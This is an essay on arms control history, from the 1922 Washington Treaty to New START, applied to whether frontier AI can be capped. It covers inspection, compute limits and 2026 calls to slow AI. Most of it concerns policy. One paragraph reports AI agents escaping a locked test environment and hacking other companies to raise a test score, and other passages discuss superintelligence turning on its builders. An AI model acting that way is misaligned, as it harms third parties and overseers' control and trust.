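In Lamberth and Scharre's account, a government weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". A weapon is valuable if it is effective, does something no other weapon can, or gives a decisive advantage in battle. It is horrible if it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately, or threatens to upset the peace or the political order. Governments want limits when the horror outweighs the value. Whether those limits succeed depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether countries can check on each other, and how many countries have to agree. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that limits have mostly succeeded for weapons that are "not especially valuable".

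Lamberth and Scharre's main example compares nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet the nuclear powers have kept them, while most governments have renounced chemical weapons. They attribute the difference to military value. But gas has some military value too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a longer version of the same work, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out that the mere threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. They say it is too simple to think that governments can never ban a weapon with military value.

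The comparison is better evidence about owning weapons than about using them. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while Iraq and Syria have both used gas. Fear of retaliation in kind probably affects use as much as the weapon's value does. Germany murdered people with gas during the Second World War but, as Scharre and Lamberth note, never used it against powers that could retaliate.

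The Washington Treaty fits this account awkwardly, because nobody limited battleships for being inhumane. Scharre and Lamberth say that the powers wanted to avoid a costly arms race, and they count a weapon as horrible if it is likely to start one. This stretches the meaning of "horrible" a long way. Rivals are most likely to race for weapons they value highly, so more valuable weapons also tend to count as more horrible. The account then gives much less reason to expect valuable weapons to escape limits.

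### Three limits from the Cold War and after

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, repeatedly capped nuclear forces that both sides thought decisive. The SALT I interim agreement, signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Americans kept 1,054 land-based silos and the Soviets 1,618. The Americans could also have up to 710 submarine launch tubes, and the Soviets 950.

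The Americans accepted the smaller numbers partly because they were not planning to build more silos. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that month, explains that missiles with several warheads (MIRVs) would raise the number of warheads on the main land-based force from about 1,100 to about 2,100. SALT I limited neither warheads nor mobile land-based launchers. A narrative published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) records that the Soviets opposed freezing a type of launcher that neither side had, while the Americans wanted to ban it because it would be hard to verify.

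SALT I therefore resembled the 1922 cap on carriers, which also left governments room to build what they most wanted. SALT I is still a counterexample, because neither side thought intercontinental missiles were losing their value. According to the briefing notes, the freeze stopped Soviet building programmes, though the Soviets might not have gone further anyway.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed at the same time, limited defences against those missiles. A country with a reliable nationwide defence could have attacked without much fear of a reply, and its rival would have had strong reason to build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side to defend only two areas, its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each (Department of State, 1972). The Americans had to abandon a site already under construction in Montana. The treaty also banned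 developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

Believers in missile defence could support the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if they cared more about stopping the other side's defences than about building their own. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. The United States withdrew in 2002.

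New START took effect in 2011 and set equal limits for the United States and Russia. Each could deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to an official compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

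Russia then offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The next day, an American official told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. Nuclear weapons had been just as decisive in 2010, when the two presidents signed the treaty. Since then, relations had collapsed, and the Americans had become more worried about nuclear powers outside the treaty, especially China.

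Scharre and Lamberth, writing before Russia suspended New START, rate the caps on nuclear forces from SALT I to New START as successful but call the naval treaties short-lived. This is rather harsh, since the naval limits lasted fourteen years and SALT I was meant to last only five.

### Capping a weapon and abolishing it

These treaties capped weapons but did not abolish them. Scharre and Lamberth themselves cite the Cold War agreements as evidence that governments will regulate weapons they would not ban. Their claim about valuable weapons is much more convincing for bans than for caps.

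A ban makes a small amount of cheating far more dangerous. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a world without nuclear weapons would be full of "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild them. He argued that every crisis would then be a nuclear crisis, because the first country to get a few weapons could coerce the rest (Schelling 2009, *A world without nuclear weapons?*, extract printed by the blog Marginal Revolution).

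Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because hidden weapons give a smaller advantage when rivals are also armed. A country that hides ten warheads when everyone else has none is the world's only nuclear power. If it and its rival each have 1,550, the extra ten give it a lead of less than 1 per cent.

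A secretly built battleship would have given a country less advantage under the 1922 limits than under a complete ban. The British and American ceilings each allowed fifteen ships of the largest size. By the US Naval War College's rule of squares, which measures a fleet's fighting strength by the square of its number of ships, a secret sixteenth would have added about 14 per cent. Under a complete ban, rivals would have had no battleships to oppose a hidden one.

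### When doubt about a weapon matters

A simple model can illustrate how much a government needs to doubt a weapon before it accepts a limit. Suppose it accepts when

M > p × L

where M is the money saved, p is the chance that the weapon proves decisive, and L is the loss to expect in that case if a rival gains an edge by cheating or by getting a better ratio. Saving money can matter even to a rich government. The 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency notes that governments between the wars could often have afforded the weapons, but would have had to raise taxes or cut popular programmes at home.

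All the numbers in the table are invented. The limit saves 50. A believer in the weapon puts p at 0.9 and a sceptic puts it at 0.2.

| Terms of the limit | L | p × L for the believer | p × L for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and cheating is easy to detect | 40 | 36: accepts | 8: accepts |
| Unequal, or cheating is hard to detect | 200 | 180: refuses | 40: accepts |
| Unequal, and cheating is hard to detect | 1,000 | 900: refuses | 200: refuses |

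Doubt about whether the weapon is decisive changes a government's decision only if L is between about 56 and 250. When L is 40, even a government certain that the weapon is decisive should accept the terms, because it saves more than it stands to lose. When L is 1,000, even a government that doubts this should refuse.

Britain's position in 1922 was close to the top row. It had parity, and ships were hard to hide, so even Beatty, who believed in the battleship, could accept a limit. Japan's L was larger because it was limited to 60 per cent, so its government was the most likely to need doubts about the battleship in order to sign. But Kato reduced L by getting the freeze on Pacific fortifications, and his government also stood to save a great deal of money.

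The model treats M as fixed, which is too simple. A government sure that a weapon was useless would stop buying it without a treaty, so a limit would save it nothing. Coe and Vaynman leave this case out of their own model because a state that does not want to arm has nothing to negotiate about. Governments therefore need some belief in a weapon before they want to limit it.

The model also leaves out the benefit of restraining a rival. If R is the danger the limit removes, the condition becomes M + p × R > p × L. When R is greater than L, a stronger belief in the weapon makes the limit more attractive. This may be why Churchill wanted both new British capital ships and a building holiday that also bound the Americans.

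### New weapons of unknown value

Uncertainty can also make governments refuse limits. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a government unsure what a new weapon can do may prefer to keep the option of using it. Continued research may cost little, and the government can decide later whether to build. If it accepts a ban and the weapon turns out to be decisive, a rival may have a long lead. A one-in-five chance of this can be enough to make a government refuse, as in the bottom row of the table.

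An early limit on poison gas failed. In 1899 governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread it, but the wording did not cover canisters, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Germany was looking for a war-winning weapon at a time when nobody knew how useful gas would be.

But governments have also banned weapons before anyone relied on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that such bans can be easier because no armed force has to give up a weapon it already uses. Other weapons could also do much the same job, which probably helped. For example, a country with missiles in silos and submarines did not need more on the seabed.

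The ABM Treaty's rule against testing defences in space is harder to explain this way, because nothing else could have served the same purpose. Both governments gave up an option before they could know its value, presumably because each feared the other might make it work.

A mistake does less harm when the limit is short or can be revised. SALT I was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller agreement, and the Washington Treaty had an expiry date and provided for a review.

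### Why inspection can make a limit harder to accept

Better inspection should reduce L, but it can create a danger of its own. Coe and Vaynman analyse this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches for signs of it. Without inspectors, and leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an unfinished one. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is the gain from getting the weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, because a successful weapon soon becomes known and an unfinished programme may be discovered. The right side is its expected gain.

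Suppose, again with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, S is 100 and k is 5. If the gain from the weapon is 300, the other side needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If the gain is 500, it needs at least a 94 per cent chance. A more decisive weapon requires closer monitoring, but that alone does not rule out a limit. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

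In practice, inspectors checking a base for forbidden weapons can also learn where it is weak, how good its permitted weapons are, or where to aim. Inspection has to be close enough to reassure the inspecting side without giving it information that makes an attack or an arms race more attractive, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

President Dwight Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. It might have reduced the fear of surprise attack. But SIPRI's *The politics of verification* explains that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about targets, which the flights would have supplied. The Soviets refused. According to a declassified history from the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, they usually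 called inspection before complete disarmament an excuse for espionage.

Between the wars, British ministers similarly feared that arms inspectors would discover how low the country's stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". He had France in mind as well as Britain's enemies, since the French might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, but the Admiralty told the Cabinet in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to count warships or measure their guns. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft.

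Their best test of the theory compares two attempts to freeze the same kind of weapon. Negotiations over missiles failed in 1964 but succeeded in SALT I in 1972, a difference they attribute to better satellite photography. Intercontinental missiles had not become less decisive in those eight years. But the missile balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviets with far fewer missiles than the Americans, whereas by 1972 they had more launchers.

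The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is stronger evidence about inspection. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which were carried on vehicles and were hard for satellites to track. In the early 1980s the Americans had proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

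Governments can also demand inspection because they do not want a limit. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT I, recalled that President Richard Nixon told the delegation to insist on inspectors if the Soviets proposed banning MIRVs. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. The Americans were already putting MIRVs on their missiles, so in that case the value of the weapon probably mattered more than the difficulty of checking a ban.

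Where limits are hard to monitor, the difficulty depends largely on the weapon's physical form and where it is made. Weapons that are small, quick to build and similar to civilian goods require more intrusive inspection, and inspectors are more likely to see other secrets if the weapons are made at a military site. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power.

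## Whether frontier AI resists limits because it is thought decisive

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has more in common with cyber weapons than with warships, and no governments have agreed to cap it. That may be because they expect it to decide the rivalry between the United States and China, on the theory that ministers readily gave up battleships in 1922 only because they had stopped believing in them.

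### The race to win

American officials often talk as if AI will be decisive. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a March 2026 document in which the White House tells Congress to stop states from acting against the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In May President Donald Trump postponed an order setting up a voluntary government review of new models, saying that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker order, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." But the "ultimate threat" he described was somebody using AI to make something far worse than Covid, and an American lead would not remove that danger.

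Chinese officials talk less about winning. Chen Yixin, the head of State Security, called in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* for research into the risks of frontier technologies and for "special protection of national strategic assets". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants rules because it is behind, and that it would break them while American law held American companies to them. They would rather have the United States deny China advanced chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

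Ferguson also thinks China is behind, but he concludes that the two countries should negotiate. He believes that Beijing has good reason to fear an American cyberattack, and that it might move against Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, before China's position gets worse. American debts and the strain of the war with Iran make an arms race unwise for Washington too. Ferguson considers AI a potential weapon of mass destruction and still wants arms control, but the two governments would have to agree to it.

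He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces, which is an awkward precedent for his argument. The events of 1922 suit it better, since Japan accepted 60 per cent partly because the treaty also shrank the American fleet.

Whether the weaker side accepts limits depends largely on whether it expects to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. But Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated in May that tighter export controls would give the United States about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI industry. A Chinese leader might prefer to wait because the gap between models is small, or prefer a deal if they expected such a large disadvantage in computing power.

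### When the weapon endangers its builder

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, might turn on those who built it, which a battleship could not do. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions from people who want the United States to race for it: that it is coming and that it would be decisive. They then ask what follows for a government that cares above all about its own survival.

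They write that AI would have to improve very suddenly to be decisive in war, because otherwise rivals would keep up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a country that had lost the race could still threaten retaliation. Both conditions make the race more dangerous for the leader. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres first. A sudden leap would leave little time to learn how to control the system, and a system able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower its owner. Even if the owner kept control, a few officials or executives would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

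Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did. These are their payoffs for one state, where a higher number is better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state builds | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, their printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, which their text makes clear is not what they meant.)

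If q is the chance that the rival holds back, this state should do the same when

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

or whenever q is above one in nine. It could trust its rival very little and still keep the bargain, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspection could be far from perfect. But the result depends on the 0, which makes falling behind only slightly worse than an equal race. Anyone who fears a decisive Chinese lead would choose a much lower number. At −20, q has to exceed about 72 per cent.

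They also give an example in which racing is the better choice. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if it does not. If domination by China is as bad as extinction, building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and waiting carries a 20 per cent risk, so the United States builds. The choice would reverse if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent, or if new evidence raised the estimated risk of losing control to 30 per cent.

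An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation the "suicide region". Both governments know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Only the winner would gain the advantage, even though everyone shares the danger. A government will therefore hold back only if it believes that the danger is real and that holding back would reduce it.

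The earlier condition for accepting a limit, M > p × L, set the money saved against the loss expected from a rival's edge. With danger to the builder, it becomes

M + p × c × H > p × L

Here c is the chance that a decisive AI escapes its builder's control, and H is the harm to the builder if it does. The new term includes p because only a very powerful AI could do such harm. M can also be negative, because AI, unlike battleships, produces income that a country would lose under a limit.

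All the numbers in the table are again invented. L is 1,000, H is 5,000, and p is still 0.9 for the believer and 0.2 for the sceptic. Each result is the left side of the condition minus the right, so a government accepts when the result is positive.

| Effect of the limit on income | c | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 50 | 0% | −850: refuses | −150: refuses |
| Saves 50 | 30% | 500: accepts | 150: accepts |
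| Costs 200 | 10% | −650: refuses | −300: refuses |
| Costs 200 | 30% | 250: accepts | −100: refuses |

When c exceeds L/H, which is 20 per cent here, a stronger belief in the weapon makes a limit more attractive. In the last row, only the believer accepts the limit, which is the opposite of what the theory about 1922 predicts.

The Lowy Institute's objection still applies, because a government should count only the danger that the limit would remove. If a rival might well cheat and lose control of its own AI, the limit might remove only half of the danger. Then c would have to be above 40 per cent to have the same effect.

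### A cap on computing power

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a detailed design for such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the most dangerous development, possibly for decades. The coalition would cap the number of arithmetic operations that companies run on specialised chips to train a model. Scher and colleagues chose a quantity that inspectors could measure, as the negotiators at Washington did with tonnage.

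| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No restriction |

The agreement's cap would stop companies from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came out in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could go on using existing models. The Washington Treaty was less strict, because it let navies build new battleships about as large as most of the best ones afloat.

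To enforce the cap, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and put them in monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) elsewhere. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate in practice, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The rule would therefore be much better at preventing large secret training runs than small ones.

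Better methods would weaken the cap from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit could match one that takes 243 times as much computing today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They would therefore also ban some research and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The 1922 negotiators did not try to restrict research, and naval architects remained free to work on better ships.

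Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead and useful AI, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept it. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals would join a coalition by pointing to wartime alliances, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Germany. In most such cases the enemy was easy to identify and had already attacked someone. People still disagree about whether superintelligence would be hostile, or whether anyone can build it. The essay concedes that the threat may not look clear yet but predicts it will become clearer.

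### If AI decides less than people expect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the premise of the AI race. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed economies over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. On this view, a few months' lead in the best model is worth little, because most of the benefit comes from putting a technology to wide use. They would rather make society more resilient than try to stop AI from spreading.

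Katzke and Futerman accept part of this argument. They write that if AI improved and spread gradually, a country could stay competitive without leading, and nobody would gain a decisive military advantage. Their case for limits applies only to a sudden leap in AI.

Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran, with AI helping to choose them. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in the bombing. Despite the bombing, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and by June the American government had tacitly admitted that it could not reopen the strait by force without unacceptable consequences. The battleship's critics had similarly said in 1920 that a navy could be strong enough to destroy an enemy fleet and still fail to secure the use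 of the sea.

On the other hand, Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, one of them 27 years old. An attacker could exploit such flaws without waiting for factories to be redesigned. But Anthropic expected other developers to match the model within six to 18 months, so the advantage might be large but brief.

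Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people were already adopting AI unusually fast and that AI could speed up its own development. As an example of fast adoption, Dodge and Hochberg note that Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies offered DeepSeek-R1 to customers within days or weeks of its release. Offering a model is much easier than reorganising a business around it, so this example does not settle the argument. Scher and colleagues object to relying on resilience because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to launch than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might be ahead for a time.

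A minister in 1921 who doubted the battleship's value could save money by limiting battleships. But a government that doubts AI is decisive, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, has little reason to want a cap, because it would lose income and gain little safety. If such doubts spread, governments would probably become less willing to limit AI.

### Counting ships and counting chips

| | Battleships in 1922 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
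|---|---|---|
| Owners | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Income | None | Subscriptions and sales to businesses |
| Uses | War and the threat of it | Office work, programming, research and war |
| What inspectors could count | Hulls, tons and guns | Chips, data centres and electricity |
| Time to build | Two years or more | Four to 12 months for a large data centre |
| Improvements that are hard to see | Few | Better training methods |

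Income is probably the largest difference between battleships and frontier AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. Ferguson cites a forecast that large technology companies could spend up to $9 trillion in five years, and an estimate that they would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue to earn a 10 per cent return on it. The Admiralty had expected that a few million pounds a year would keep the armament firms alive, but compensating AI investors would cost any government far more.

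Companies with this much at stake also have a reason to warn about China. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include a founder of OpenAI, raised more than $125 million in a year. It argues that AI rules would stifle innovation and help China gain superiority. Its backers may well believe this, but they would have a financial reason to oppose the rules even if they didn't. Lloyd George's motives are hard to judge for the same reason, since his doubts about the battleship also helped save his government money.

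Dodge and Hochberg think AI is the wrong sort of thing to count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a fraudulent email campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the passage that makes this argument. It is a good objection to banning military uses of AI, but a weaker one to capping training, because an inspector would only need to know how much computing a company had used. Their own policy of denying chips to China also assumes that governments can keep track of chips. They report that this already works badly, since at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted American chips through cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet.

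Katzke and Futerman agree that governments could not limit AI in general. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to single out because it would need very large data centres that satellites could see. Governments could also keep military computing in separate buildings, so that inspectors learned fewer secrets. This partly answers Coe and Vaynman's worry about inspection, but it would fail if developers learned to train across many small sites or with far fewer chips.

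These differences would remain even if no leader thought AI was decisive. Companies would still want the income, and inspectors would still struggle to notice better methods. This belief may make governments less willing to limit AI, but it is not needed to explain why they have not done so.

### How a limit might end

Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what its makers intend. They also suggest requiring strong controls against misuse and agreement among experts that the methods work. Finke points out that such conditions are hard to judge. A fixed end date is easy to check, but AI might still be unsafe by then, and companies could spend the agreement's last years preparing to race again. A panel of experts could judge safety better, though governments might not want to be bound by its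 opinion.

He recommends a limit of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far, and a country outside the agreement with enough chips might become a serious competitor in about that time. The Washington Treaty's notice period was two years, the time Jellicoe allowed for building a capital ship. Both notice periods would give the other members time to respond before a new rival was ready.

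Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could build frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Treaty. His dates for that treaty are wrong. He gives it a minimum life of about fourteen years but then writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period". Japan gave notice in December 1934, less than thirteen years after the signing, and the treaty ended in December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed. It helps his argument that no power got out early, but the treaty still ended at the first opportunity, which in his own plan would come after five years.

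The 1922 powers allowed eight years before their technical review. If the computing needed to train a given AI kept falling threefold a year, it would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

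A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatories when Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and IFP, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. OpenAI supported them, saying in a statement that AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

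The companies gave up little by making this request, because it did not commit anyone to slowing down. The request is still evidence that people who believe in a technology do not always resist limits on it. The people who build AI are among those who expect the most from it, and many of them wanted the means to restrain it because they thought it was dangerous.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of development, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, state legislators who had written AI safety laws also urged the companies to slow down together. Karpf agreed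 that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the leading company help set the pace.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. The law would also set a "speed limit" on AI that helps build better AI, under which a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before working on its successor. Anthropic already had a 14-day version in place, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

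Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He therefore believes that AI could be both decisive and dangerous, and he wants a slower race. But if only American companies observed the speed limit, each wait would use up two or three months of a lead that Finke puts at about seven months. Borah's pause in American building, which the US Senate never ordered, would have had the same drawback.

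Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules against their competitors. Ferguson reports that Sacks also opposed the order that Trump postponed in May. Trump defended that delay by pointing to the lead over China, but the charge of regulatory capture does not depend on AI having military value.

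A November essay in the party journal *Qiushi* warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an explosion in their intelligence could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that some people close to the Chinese leadership take seriously the danger AI poses to whoever builds it, or at least want others to think they do. But it does not commit the Chinese government to a limit, and it could also serve China's interest in slowing the country that leads in AI, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect.

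The two governments had begun to talk by then. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

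Neither government's account of the September agreement mentions a cap on training, chips or models. Hughes, by contrast, opened the Washington Conference with a list of ships to scrap. IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify a future agreement. They could do this work while still unsure whether AI is decisive, and neither could trust a cap unless the work had been done.
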